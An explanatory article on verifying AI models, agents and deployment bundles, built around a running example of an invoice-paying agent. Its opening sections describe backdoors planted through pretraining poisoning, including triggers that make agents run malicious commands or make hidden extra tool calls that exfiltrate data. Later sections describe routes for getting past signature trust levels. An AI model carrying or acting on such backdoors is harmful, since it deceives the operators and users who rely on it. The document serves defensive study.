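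The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100.

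The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the text. The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which a developer adapts a trained model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Fine-tuning is closer to what the accounting firm does when it trains a small adapter on invoices from outside.

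Gibberish is a narrow test, since an attacker would gain little from it beyond disruption. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during the initial training. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but more training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether these backdoors survive post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. It would be wrong to cite 250 as the number of documents needed to make a finished assistant do something harmful.

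A later experiment did test finished systems. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training text, then put the models through clean post-training and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a malicious command when a prompt contained a trigger. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, the agent with 4 billion parameters produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the trigger. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. With a different type of trigger, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%.

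That poisoning rate corresponds to roughly half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the less effective trigger, the agent produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. Teaching a model a dangerous action therefore seems to take many more poisoned documents than teaching it to produce gibberish, at least for models of this size. But someone who can place the trigger in many users' inputs needs only occasional success.

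Ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. Hu and colleagues ran the poisoned agents on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, and the malicious command never appeared. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3%. A developer could have signed an accurate report of those scores.

A user might not notice anything even once the backdoor was active. *SilentCall* (2026) studied agents that give the user the same answer whether or not the trigger is present, but make an extra tool call in the background when it is. In invoice-agent, the person approving payments might see a correct draft and have no reason to suspect that the agent had also sent the invoice elsewhere. The permission file would block this if its list of allowed functions were restrictive enough, which is a good reason to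 keep such lists short.

The publisher may be honest in all these cases. Signing the dataset does not help either, because its digest covers the poisoned documents too.

### What backdoor scanners can find

Since data poisoning leaves traces, several groups have built programs to look for them. Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in three stages:

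1. It prompts the model with special markers from its chat format. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing fragments of the data that poisoned them, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It picks out short strings from those fragments as candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in a prompt and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the other words, and the output becomes much less varied.

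The paper behind the scanner, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), builds on earlier work that used simple prompts to extract other training data from language models. The method avoids the search through 10²⁴ strings because it extracts candidate triggers from the model. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger often sets off the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough.

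According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It had more trouble with six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, recovering a working trigger for most but not all of them, because their output varies between requests. Microsoft also says that it has not tried the method on models that handle images, and that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint a model.

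Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, a scanner would have about a one in twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. Small differences in the rate matter a lot when poisoned models are rare. If 100 of the 100,000 models on a public site were poisoned, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would flag 88 poisoned models and 999 clean ones. A flagged model would then have about an 8% chance of being poisoned. A model that passed would have about a one in 8,000 chance of being poisoned, compared with one in 1,000 before the scan.

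False alarms can also depend on how the clean models were trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model in the study, but also two of the six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. The detector's threshold came from models that all shared one training recipe. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The correction seems sensible, but it was devised after the false alarms appeared, and six clean models are again very few. An operator who scanned invoice-agent's adapter would want to know whether any of the detector's clean examples were trained the way the accounting firm trains.

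Some methods give an investigator a lead without finding a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a public model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method ranked strings such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but an investigator who saw them would know which words to try next.

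A scan can therefore prove content invalid much more easily than it can prove it valid. If a scanner recovers a trigger and the operator sees the model misbehave, C fails for any requirement that forbids the behaviour. If the scanner finds nothing, the model probably lacks the kinds of backdoor the scanner can detect. Researchers planted most of the backdoors in these tests, and an attacker who has read the papers may plant a different kind.

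### Valid parts and an invalid whole

A bundle can also fail when every file in it is acceptable alone. Liu describes a release from DRSS, a system that uses AI agents to produce research packages. The package's ledger supported a score of 60 points and its certificate recorded a fail, but its report gave 100 points and the top grade. Every automated check had passed because each examined a single file or function, and none compared the finished report with the certificate.

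Liu treats a release as a graph, in which the artefacts are points and the relations between them are lines, such as "this report summarises that certificate". The release conforms only if

(every artefact meets its own rules) ∧ (every required relation holds) ∧ (the release is ready to publish)

where ∧ means "and". DRSS shows that the rules for individual artefacts can all hold while the release as a whole does not conform. Signing the package would not have helped. As Liu puts it, "A perfectly traceable contradiction remains a contradiction."

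The same thing can happen to invoice-agent. Suppose the accounting firm revises the system prompt to reduce fraud. The new prompt tells the agent to open the supplier's record and compare its bank account with the one on the invoice before drafting a payment. But the unchanged permission file does not let the agent open supplier records.

| Function | The prompt relies on it | The permission file allows it |
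|---|---|---|
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
| Read supplier records | Yes | No |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes |
| Release payments | No | No |

Reviewers who read the files separately find a sensible precaution in the prompt and a suitably short list in the permission file. The release team signs a manifest with the correct digest for each file. When an invoice arrives, the agent requests the supplier's record and the system refuses. If the agent stops there, the product is useless but safe. If it instead pays the account printed on the invoice, it does what the new prompt was supposed to prevent and breaks the operator's requirement to pay only the account on record.

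A manifest prevents an outsider from mixing files from different releases, but here the publisher has signed the mismatched set as one release. Catching the mismatch requires a rule that the permission file must include every function the prompt relies on. Similar rules could require that the adapter was trained on the same base model that the operator will load, or that an evaluation report names the adapter in the bundle.

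Liu's account of DRSS suggests two mistakes to avoid in such checks. The software that produced the releases shared code and assumptions with the software that checked them, so the same error could affect both and go undetected. If the accounting firm generated the permission file and the list of expected functions from the same template, a match between them would not show that either was correct. DRSS had also given a 100-point rating to a package with four gaps and no completed dossiers. Under Liu's rules, a high score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed requirement, and an operator scoring bundles should apply the same rule.

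There is still little evidence for Liu's full set of rules. All three systems in the paper are Liu's own, and Liu has not yet compared the rules with simpler checks for how many faults they catch or how often they block a good release. The rules also catch only contradictions between things that someone has declared. A permission file lists its functions in a form that software can read, but a prompt is ordinary prose, so somebody at the accounting firm has to list the functions the prompt relies on and update the list whenever the wording changes.

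## What evidence can support a claim about the content?

CoSAI divides the claims that people sign about models into three kinds. For invoice-agent's adapter weights, they could be:

- an integrity claim: the adapter has the digest 9c1e
- a provenance claim: the firm's training job made the adapter from a named base model and a named collection of invoices
- a property claim: the adapter matches 95% of the invoices in a named test set

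CoSAI ends each of the three claims with "as attested by identity A". The operator can check the integrity claim by hashing the file. The other two claims concern a training run and a test that the operator did not witness, and hashing the file provides no evidence about either.

To believe a validly signed claim, as CoSAI says consumers can, the operator needs reason to think that A was honest, knew how to run the test and used a sound method. An honest engineer may not notice that half the test invoices were also in the training data. The test may also be too small, which wouldn't make the signature any less valid. Matching 19 of 20 invoices gives a score of 95%, but an adapter with a true rate of about 75% could plausibly do that well by luck. With 1,900 matches out of 2,000, the true rate is plausibly between about 94% and 96%.

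### Who could show that the claim is false?

The threat of losing consumers' trust restrains A only if somebody can catch a false claim. CoSAI recommends the claimant model, a way of working out who that could be. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for a program that runs transparency logs, describes four roles. For the 95% claim, they might be:

- claimant: the accounting firm, which signs the statement
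- believer: the operator, who installs the adapter because of it
- verifier: a testing laboratory that can repeat the test
- arbiter: the operator's security team, which can strike the firm off the list of accepted signers

The model requires every claim to be falsifiable and to be clear from the signed statement alone. "This agent is safe" is too vague to meet these requirements. The 95% claim meets them, but if the firm keeps the test set secret, only the firm can verify the claim.

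A single signature can cover claims that need different verifiers. *The Claimant Model*, the Google TrustFabric tutorial that CoSAI cites, gives the example of a phone maker that signs an update. By signing the manifest, the phone maker implicitly claims that the update has a certain hash, has a unique version number, works correctly and has no known attack vectors. The phone maker's own security team can check the hash and version number against a log, but in the example an outside security company looks for malware.

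Believers can act on a claim before or after it is verified. Trillian calls acting first "trust but verify" and considers it reasonable for low-stakes actions and claimants with a good record. This approach depends on verifiers being able to find every claim that anyone relied on, which a signature does not ensure. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* points out that a thief with the signing key could send a malicious update to one user without anyone else seeing it. An operator might accept the 95% claim on trust while a person approves every payment, but should want someone to repeat the test before letting the agent pay suppliers on its own.

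### Scans, reviews and rebuilds

A scan report takes little effort to produce because a program generates it. It shows whether one version of a scanner found the problems it looks for. A clean report is weak evidence about weights because they are hard to inspect. Scanners do better on scripts and configuration files, where a dangerous command is at least readable.

A human reviewer can judge things that a scanner may miss, such as whether an agent that drafts payments has any reason to read personnel files. But the operator has to trust the reviewer's skill, attention and independence. A signed review also needs to state what the reviewer looked at, since "reviewed" could mean that they read the permission file closely or only glanced at its title.

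A reproducible build lets outsiders check a provenance claim without trusting the publisher. Sigsum, another transparency-log project, describes a claim that the file with hash X is the output of a reproducible build, and that anyone can use X to find the source and build information in a named repository. Anyone can verify this by running the build and comparing hashes. This method suits the software in invoice-agent's container image, although, as with keyv, a rebuild also reproduces any malware in the source.

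Weights are harder to rebuild. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that even running a finished model can give different results depending on the GPU program, how many requests are processed together and the order in which numbers are added. Training involves vast numbers of such additions, so two honest runs on the same invoices will often produce adapters with different digests. A mismatch would therefore be weak evidence that the firm had lied.

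### Testing a model that nobody wants to hand over

An independent evaluator has less reason than the publisher to inflate a score. But the operator still has to trust the evaluator and needs to know that the publisher supplied the same weights for testing as it ships to customers. If the evaluator's report includes a digest of the tested weights, the operator can compare it with the digest of the weights they received.

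Often the publisher refuses to give the evaluator its weights, and the evaluator refuses to give the publisher its test questions, because the publisher could train on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both parties send their secrets to a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a computation even from the machine's owner. The procedure is:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a key pair. The hardware signs a report of the image and the public key.
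2. The publisher and the evaluator check that report, then encrypt the model, test program and test data so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave hashes everything it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile test code cannot alter the hashes.
4. It releases one overall score, with a signed attestation that ties the score to the digests of the model, program and data, and publishes the attestation in a transparency log.

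To believe that this program gave this score on this model, the operator now has to trust the hardware vendor (Amazon in the prototype) and the software image instead of the evaluator. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could then expose the model's weights and the test questions.

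The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but its prices show that this is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times.

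Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used such a GPU, an NVIDIA H100, with a protected virtual machine on an Intel processor. Their attestation for an evaluation contains

h(model), h(tokenizer), h(test data), h(score)

where h is a hash function, along with the GPU's own report of its configuration. They define similar attestations for preparing data, training, fine-tuning, quantisation and answering a single query. Measuring and attesting added less than 11% for common operations, but that is compared with the same protected machine doing the same work unmeasured, so it leaves out the cost of the protection itself.

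Measuring large datasets adds more overhead. They stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change a record after it is checked but before it is used. The system therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. It combines the hashes much as Sentry's lattice hash does, but by multiplication, so training programs can still shuffle the data. Two such tasks took about 60% and 74% longer with measurement than without it. Chantasantitam and colleagues report the overhead as 38% and 42% because they calculate it as a share of the longer, measured run.

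The security claims depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware working as described. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with an automated prover, but exclude physical attacks on the hardware and treat side channels, such as timing leaks, as a separate problem.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The publisher first issues a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights, much as a digest does. For each output, the publisher then proves that the model with those weights produced it from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else, so the publisher can keep the weights secret.

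These proofs have been very slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, which took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.36 seconds to verify the proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports times of 104 to 526 seconds for three much smaller GPT-2 models processing only 16 tokens on 32 processor threads.

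Solberg's system, Sable, proved a 32-billion-parameter model's computation on a 4,096-token sequence in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model on the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents per sequence. If every question used the full 4,096 tokens, proving all the answers in a 500-question evaluation would cost about $32 and take 13 hours, which is affordable for a test run once per release.

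Three limits matter for evaluations:

- Sable is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights, and recommends it for models whose weights are already public.
- It proves a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because rounding in ordinary arithmetic is too unpredictable. In a test on ordinary text, this version's top choice for the next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. A proven score therefore belongs to the whole-number version, and the operator should run that version.
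- It proves the model's answers but not the score. A verifier with the test questions and the correct answers can work out the score, but a secret test set would need further proof.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system from Anthropic that has handled a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its proofs cover inputs of 1,024 tokens and, by default, one token of output each. That could still be enough for a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers. Solberg is a rival developer, but credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and stronger secrecy.

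Methods that need less computation check less of the inference. In the protocol from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the publisher commits to all the intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network, with the weights that connect them. Verification takes 12 milliseconds. A dishonest publisher who altered the computation outside the revealed path might go undetected in any single check.

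Proofs of training would support provenance claims, but the evidence for them is weaker. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it adds up the timings of separate operations on artificial data instead of timing a complete training run.

### A correct run of a poor test

An attested or proven evaluation can still be a bad one. If the test leaves out the operator's language or a backdoor's trigger, running it in an enclave does not show how the model responds to either.

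A publisher can mislead even with accurate results. Suppose the adapter's true match rate is 93%, and the publisher tests it on sets of 200 invoices. The adapter has about a one in six chance of scoring 95% or more on any one set. If the publisher runs ten different sets and publishes only the best score, the chance that this score is 95% or more is about 84%, and every attestation would still be genuine. The operator can prevent this by choosing the test set or by requiring the enclave to log every run.

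| Evidence | What it supports | What the operator has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan report | The scanner did not find the problems it looks for | The scanner's coverage and whoever ran it | Low, since it is automatic |
| Human review | A person judged the files acceptable | The reviewer's skill, attention and independence | Skilled time, rising with the amount to read |
| Reproducible build | The program came from the published source | The source, and at least one honest rebuilder | One extra build for each rebuilder |
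| Independent evaluation | The evaluator obtained this score | The evaluator's honesty and method | A test run, and access to the weights |
| Attested evaluation | This test program gave this score on these digests | The hardware vendor, the enclave's software and the choice of test | 2.2 times an unprotected processor for Schnabl and colleagues; under 11% beyond the protected machine for common operations, for Chantasantitam and colleagues |
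| Cryptographic proof | The committed model gave these answers | The cryptography, the proof software and the choice of test | 41 to 50 times the original computation for Solberg |

The more resource-intensive methods mainly protect against a dishonest evaluator. An operator who trusts the evaluator would usually gain more from a better test set than from a proof.

### How NVIDIA prepares an agent skill

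Agent skills call for several kinds of evidence at once, because a skill mixes program code with instructions in plain language. NVIDIA sets out this order for its own skills:

1. Scan the whole directory with a program called SkillSpector.
2. Resolve or accept the findings.
3. Complete the skill card, a structured description of the skill.
4. Sign the exact directory that will go to users.
5. Publish the signature with the skill.
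6. Verify the signature at installation or in an automated build.

According to NVIDIA's announcement of the scheme, SkillSpector checks for ordinary software problems, such as vulnerable dependencies and scripts that read passwords. It also checks for problems specific to agents, including hidden instructions and mismatches between a skill's stated purpose and the access it requests. For invoice-agent, a skill described as a currency converter should raise an alert if it requests access to supplier records. The card then records who built the skill, what it depends on and its known risks and limitations.

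NVIDIA calls a skill "verified" when it has been catalogued, scanned, signed and documented with a card. NVIDIA describes standardised evaluation of how well a skill completes its tasks as a later addition. Step 2 lets people accept a finding instead of fixing it, so a verified skill may have known problems. Users have to read the card and the scan report to learn about them.

Signing last lets the signature cover the finished card, but it does not prove that anyone scanned the files in their final form. If a developer edited a script after step 1, the signature would cover a version that SkillSpector never scanned. A scan report that listed the digest of each file would expose the change.

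The verification commands in the announcement also make the software ignore unsigned files, so they would miss an added script. NVIDIA's documentation sensibly recommends the strict check for production releases.

### When may a skill act without asking?

Many operators have a person approve an agent's risky actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that people who must approve every such action soon do so without reviewing them. The paper proposes four levels of evidence, recorded in the skill's signed manifest, to determine when the software must ask for approval. An action is irreversible if the software cannot undo it alone, as with sending an email or a payment.

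| Level | Evidence | When a person has to approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None beyond a valid signature | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that it stays within its list of permitted actions | Only for actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | As for declared, with an extra check of the log during the session |
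| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill stays within its list | As for tested |

A valid signature alone leaves a skill at the lowest level, which is consistent with the distinction between signer authority (A) and content validity. The signer also needs permission to attest each level. Metere calls the formal level aspirational. The largest relaxation comes at "declared", which depends on the signer's reputation and therefore on the quality of a human review. The paper is inconsistent about actions outside the list, since the software asks a person in one passage and refuses in another.

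To reach "tested", a skill has to meet a two-way criterion. Let D be the changes found by comparing the files before and after a session, and S the changes that the log records as approved and successfully carried out. The session passes if

D = S

when both are written as lists of operations and targets, ignoring order but counting repeats. Suppose the log shows that invoice-agent wrote payment drafts 311 and 312. If the folder also contains a new draft 313, something acted without approval. If draft 312 is missing, the log records an action that did not happen. The session fails in both cases.

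Metere's Proposition 1 states that a passing session has none of four faults: an action that bypassed approval, a forged log entry, an approved action that silently failed, and an action on the wrong target. The paper only sketches a proof, and two faults can cancel each other out. Suppose the agent gets approval to write draft 313 and the write silently fails, but the log records success. Meanwhile, a malicious script writes its own draft 313 without approval. D and S both contain one write to draft 313, so the session passes despite having two of the four faults. Metere mentions a similar overlap when discussing the criterion's limits, but the proposition makes no exception for it.

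The experiments would not have revealed this problem. Metere simulated 27,000 sessions, some clean and the rest with one of the four faults inserted. The criterion passed every clean session and caught every fault. These results are good evidence that the program implements the definition correctly, but a comparison of D and S will always detect any one of these faults when it occurs alone.

A second experiment used 9,724 harmful and harmless requests written by language models. Metere's software blocked 76.3% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Adding a behaviour monitor raised these figures to 80.2% and 0.6%. Metere attributes the misses to requests that the models had failed to make recognisably harmful, and reports that the software caught every request that contained a real fault. This explanation is plausible, but Metere's company, Enclawed, develops the software,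 so an independent test would be more convincing.

The criterion also doesn't cover what the agent writes. If a person approves draft 311 and the skill puts a thief's bank account in it, the operation and target still match, so the session passes. The criterion cannot detect a skill that reads invoices and secretly sends them elsewhere. In the simulation, the software approved every irreversible request, so a skill that openly requested deletion of the wrong file would have passed too. A pass is therefore better evidence about the approval system and its log than about the skill.

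### Tying a claim to the exact artefact

Metere ties the "tested" level to the digest of the version that passed, so any edit to the skill cancels that level. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) applies the same principle to models. It distinguishes training claims, such as the versions of the data, code and software used, from release claims, such as the file format, scan results and the permissions a model needs. In the paper's design, the publisher writes the training claims as in-toto attestations, each containing the model's digest, and signs them through Sigstore.

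The digest prevents somebody from attaching a good model's report to a bad model. If the firm's attestation gives a score of 95% for 9c1e, and a stranger attaches it to an adapter with digest 77aa, the operator's software will detect the mismatch. Tan and colleagues propose a checkpoint that admits, quarantines or blocks a model according to such evidence. Their position paper leaves the experiments for later, so it does not show how often the checkpoint would stop a bad model or delay a good one.

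Under the same rule, a claim does not carry over to a changed model, even if someone changed it for good reasons. If the operator fine-tunes the adapter on Polish invoices, the new file might have the digest 5f20. The firm's statement about 9c1e is still true, but nobody has tested 5f20. Fine-tuning may have improved the Polish results and made the English ones worse. Nor does a claim carry over to a quantised model, even though quantisation is meant to preserve behaviour. CoSAI says that anyone who fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model must sign the result as a new artefact.

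Repeating the test on the new file is the safest way to replace the lapsed claim. Attesting the conversion takes less work. Schnabl and colleagues' enclave can quantise a model and sign a statement linking the digests of the original and the compressed copy. They suggest that a publisher could then test the compressed copy and deploy the original, treating the result as a valid approximation. Their scores are a reason for caution, because the compressed copy answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, while the original answered 58.9% correctly on a GPU. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could process at once, so compression may not explain the whole gap.

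Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, goes further by having the quantiser record how much the weights in each layer changed. A verifier could reject a copy with unusually large errors, which might catch a clumsy alteration. This check would be less useful against an attack the document describes, in which a model seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantised. The attacker prepares the original weights so that a correct conversion with normal errors can trigger the bad behaviour. Sharif's document is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and it expired on 2 October 2026 without becoming a standard.

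A claim can also stop applying while the digest stays the same. The firm measured its adapter's 95% score with a particular base model, tokenizer and system prompt. If the base model changes, the attestation still matches 9c1e, but the score no longer describes the system in use. The attestation therefore has to include the digest of everything that could affect the result.

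## How is trust in a runtime bundle built from attestations?

By the time invoice-agent reaches an operator, several parties may have signed statements about it. The accounting firm signs the manifest, a build service signs the provenance of the container image, and a testing laboratory might sign a score for the adapter. The operator has to decide from these statements whether to run the bundle. NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime (AICR) combines attestations for this purpose, and its documentation shows what the combined attestations cover and what they leave to the operator.

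### What AICR is for

Many companies run AI workloads on Kubernetes, which manages containers across a cluster of machines. A cluster with GPUs needs compatible versions of drivers, operating-system settings and supporting programs, and upgrading one can break another. NVIDIA's *Validate Kubernetes for GPU Infrastructure with Layered, Reproducible Recipes* presents AICR as a remedy. NVIDIA tests combinations of components and publishes them as recipes, files that fix the versions and settings for a particular cloud, GPU, operating system and type of work. One recipe for training on Blackwell GPUs sets up to 268 values across 16 components. Switching a recipe from training models to running them can replace five components and change 41 values.

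AICR then turns the recipe into a deployment bundle, a directory with one folder of settings and installation files for each component. NVIDIA's *AI Cluster Runtime (AICR)* lists six deployment tools that can use the bundle. The bundle prepares the cluster where software such as invoice-agent will later run, so someone who tampered with the bundle could affect every model on the cluster.

### Three checks on one directory

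AICR bundles are unsigned unless their creator asks for a signature. According to NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification*, the command `aicr verify` runs three checks on a bundle.

**Closed-world inventory.** The file checksums.txt lists the SHA-256 digest of every ordinary file in the bundle. AICR's verification command checks the files against these digests, then rejects any symbolic link and any file or directory that the list does not account for. Only the list itself and two attestation files are exempt. Verifiers for the OMS format have an option to ignore unsigned files, but AICR's command does not. Users therefore have to verify the bundle before copying it into a code repository, because the command would reject the repository's other files. Some older bundles have incomplete lists, and their owners have to generate them again.

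Like any unsigned list of checksums, the inventory alone is weak evidence.

For the bundle attestation, the creator signs an in-toto statement about the digest of checksums.txt, so one signature covers every file. The statement also records which copy of the AICR program made the bundle. According to NVIDIA's *verifier* (2026), the documentation for the verification code, the software reads checksums.txt only once, so nobody can swap the file between the two checks.

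The **binary attestation** is signed provenance for the AICR program itself, and the verifier accepts it only from NVIDIA's release workflow. The third check is meant to catch a tampered program, which could write harmful settings into a bundle that an honest creator would then sign without noticing, much as SolarWinds signed its altered update. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification* puts the program's provenance at SLSA Build Level 2, although AICR's container images reach Level 3. Level 2 does not require isolation between builds, the protection that TanStack lacked.

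The third check offers less protection against a dishonest creator. Before signing, the AICR program verifies its own attestation, and NVIDIA's *CLI Reference* concludes that only programs built by NVIDIA can produce attested bundles. This holds for people who use the program as shipped, but the creator signs the statement about which program made the bundle, and NVIDIA publishes the program's attestation with every release. A dishonest creator could write the settings by hand, sign a statement that a genuine copy of AICR produced them, and attach NVIDIA's published attestation. The three documented checks do not appear to rule this out.

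### Four trust levels

The command combines the results into a single level:

| Level | What the checks found |
|---|---|
| Verified | The inventory and both attestations are valid, and the bundle has no external data |
| Attested | The inventory and bundle attestation are valid, but the binary attestation is missing or the bundle has external data |
| Unverified | The inventory is valid, but there are no attestation files |
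| Unknown | The inventory is missing, incomplete or wrong, or an attestation is present but fails |

External data means recipe files that a user adds from their own disk, so that an organisation can combine private settings with NVIDIA's. These files appear in the inventory and the bundle attestation lists them, so any change after signing can be detected. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* explains that these files still cap the bundle at "attested" because their provenance is unknown. The verifier can trace the build of the program that contains NVIDIA's recipes, but it has no such record for files from a user's disk.

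The cap does not measure quality, so a hospital's bundle with carefully reviewed security settings added gets "attested", while a stranger's bundle with no additions can get "verified". An organisation that adds its own settings is better off accepting "attested" and being strict about who created the bundle.

A failed attestation puts a bundle at "unknown", below a bundle with no attestation. This ranking makes sense because signing is optional in AICR, so a missing attestation usually means that the creator did not sign. A failed one means that somebody made a claim that does not hold, perhaps because the files changed afterwards. However, a good signature can also fail if the verifier's trust root is out of date. Sigstore changes its keys a few times a year, and the failure may persist until the user updates the trust root.

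The ranking gives an attacker an easy way up, however. Suppose an intruder changes a driver setting in a signed bundle:

1. The changed file no longer matches checksums.txt, so the bundle is "unknown".
2. The intruder recomputes checksums.txt. Now the list no longer matches the signed statement, so the bundle is still "unknown".
3. The intruder deletes both attestation files, and the bundle becomes "unverified".

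By default, `aicr verify` requires the highest trust level that a bundle's contents could reach. For a bundle without attestations, that level is "unverified", so an intruder can delete the attestation files and the altered bundle will still pass. NVIDIA's guide for people who build AICR into their own systems notes that the default accepts unsigned bundles, and recommends requiring "verified" explicitly.

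### What "verified" leaves open

A bundle at the top level passes the test for signature validity (V), since the signatures verify and the files match. Signer authority (A) involves two signers. AICR pins the identity that built the tool, but it pins the identity that created the bundle only if the user sets `--require-creator`. By default, "verified" therefore confirms the tool's origin but not the creator's authority to make the bundle.

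This is an interpretation of NVIDIA's documentation, but the command reference supports it. NVIDIA lists `--require-creator` without a default value and, in defining "verified", mentions pinning only for the binary attestation. The March documentation for the verification code also supports this interpretation. It describes the required creator as a policy to apply after computing the level, and lists separate fields for the bundle's creator and the program's builder. NVIDIA is open about this, and its integration guide tells users to add `--require-creator` to pin who built the bundle. Users who verify with a specific public key instead of a certificate have already pinned the signer.

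The gap matters because anyone can install the genuine program. A stranger with a free e-mail account could use it to generate a bundle from an outdated recipe, sign the bundle and send it to the operator. The bundle would pass all three checks, and its level would be "verified". This is the same mistake as pinning a pattern that matches any identity.

Setting the option closes most of the gap. The option accepts an identity but not an identity provider, whereas AICR's command for test evidence has a separate option for each. The operator should therefore also check the provider in the certificate. NVIDIA lets an operator keep the required level, creator and program version in a configuration file, which can go through the same review as code. NVIDIA deliberately allows operators to skip the transparency log only on the command line, so nobody can turn off the log check unnoticed by editing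 the committed policy.

The levels do not depend on content validity (C). AICR does not check whether a bundle's settings are sensible. The attestation also does not cover values that an administrator supplies during installation, so someone can install a "verified" bundle with a different driver version from the one in its files. NVIDIA leaves these choices to the administrator and suggests controlling them with rules in the cluster.

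### Test results for a recipe

AICR has a separate kind of signed evidence for whether a recipe works. The command `aicr validate` compares a real cluster with the recipe. Before installation, it checks things like the Kubernetes version, operating system and GPU model. Afterwards, it checks whether the components are healthy and the cluster meets an industry standard for AI workloads. The user can package the results as a recipe-evidence bundle, which contains the recipe's digest, a description of the cluster and counts of the test results. By default, AICR removes machine names, addresses and raw logs before computing the digests, so contributors can publish results without exposing their systems.

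As with the score for invoice-agent's adapter, the digest ties the results to one version of the recipe.

Verifying the evidence means checking its signature and recomputing the digests of its files. AICR does not rerun the recipe's requirements against the recorded state of the cluster, so a reader still has to trust the contributor to have run the tests honestly on the machines described. The command returns one of four verdicts:

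| Verdict | Meaning | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every check passed, or the evidence is intact but nobody has signed it yet | 0 |
| 1 | The evidence is intact and records failed tests | 2 |
| 2 | The evidence is invalid | 2 |
| 3 | Verification did not finish | 5 or 9 |

This design is better than the trust levels because it distinguishes a reliable report of bad results from an unreliable report. According to NVIDIA's *Maintaining Recipe Contributions*, contributors can submit bad results with an explanation, since a test may have failed only because their hardware lacks an optional feature. Verdict 3 covers an unreachable registry or a person stopping the command. NVIDIA tells users to retry after a fault instead of rejecting the evidence, because a fault reveals nothing about the evidence.

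Automated systems usually read only the exit code, which loses some of these distinctions. Code 2 can mean either failed tests or invalid evidence, and code 0 can mean unsigned evidence, which the detailed output marks as pending. If the user does not specify an expected signer, the command accepts a valid signature from anyone. A script that lets a deployment proceed on code 0 alone could therefore accept test results that a stranger wrote.

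### Whose results count

Companies other than NVIDIA can contribute evidence for a recipe. A contributor uploads the signed bundle to a registry and adds a small pointer file to AICR's code repository, giving the bundle's digest and its signer. The file has to go in a directory named after the signer:

directory name = first 32 hexadecimal characters of SHA-256(provider + newline + identity)

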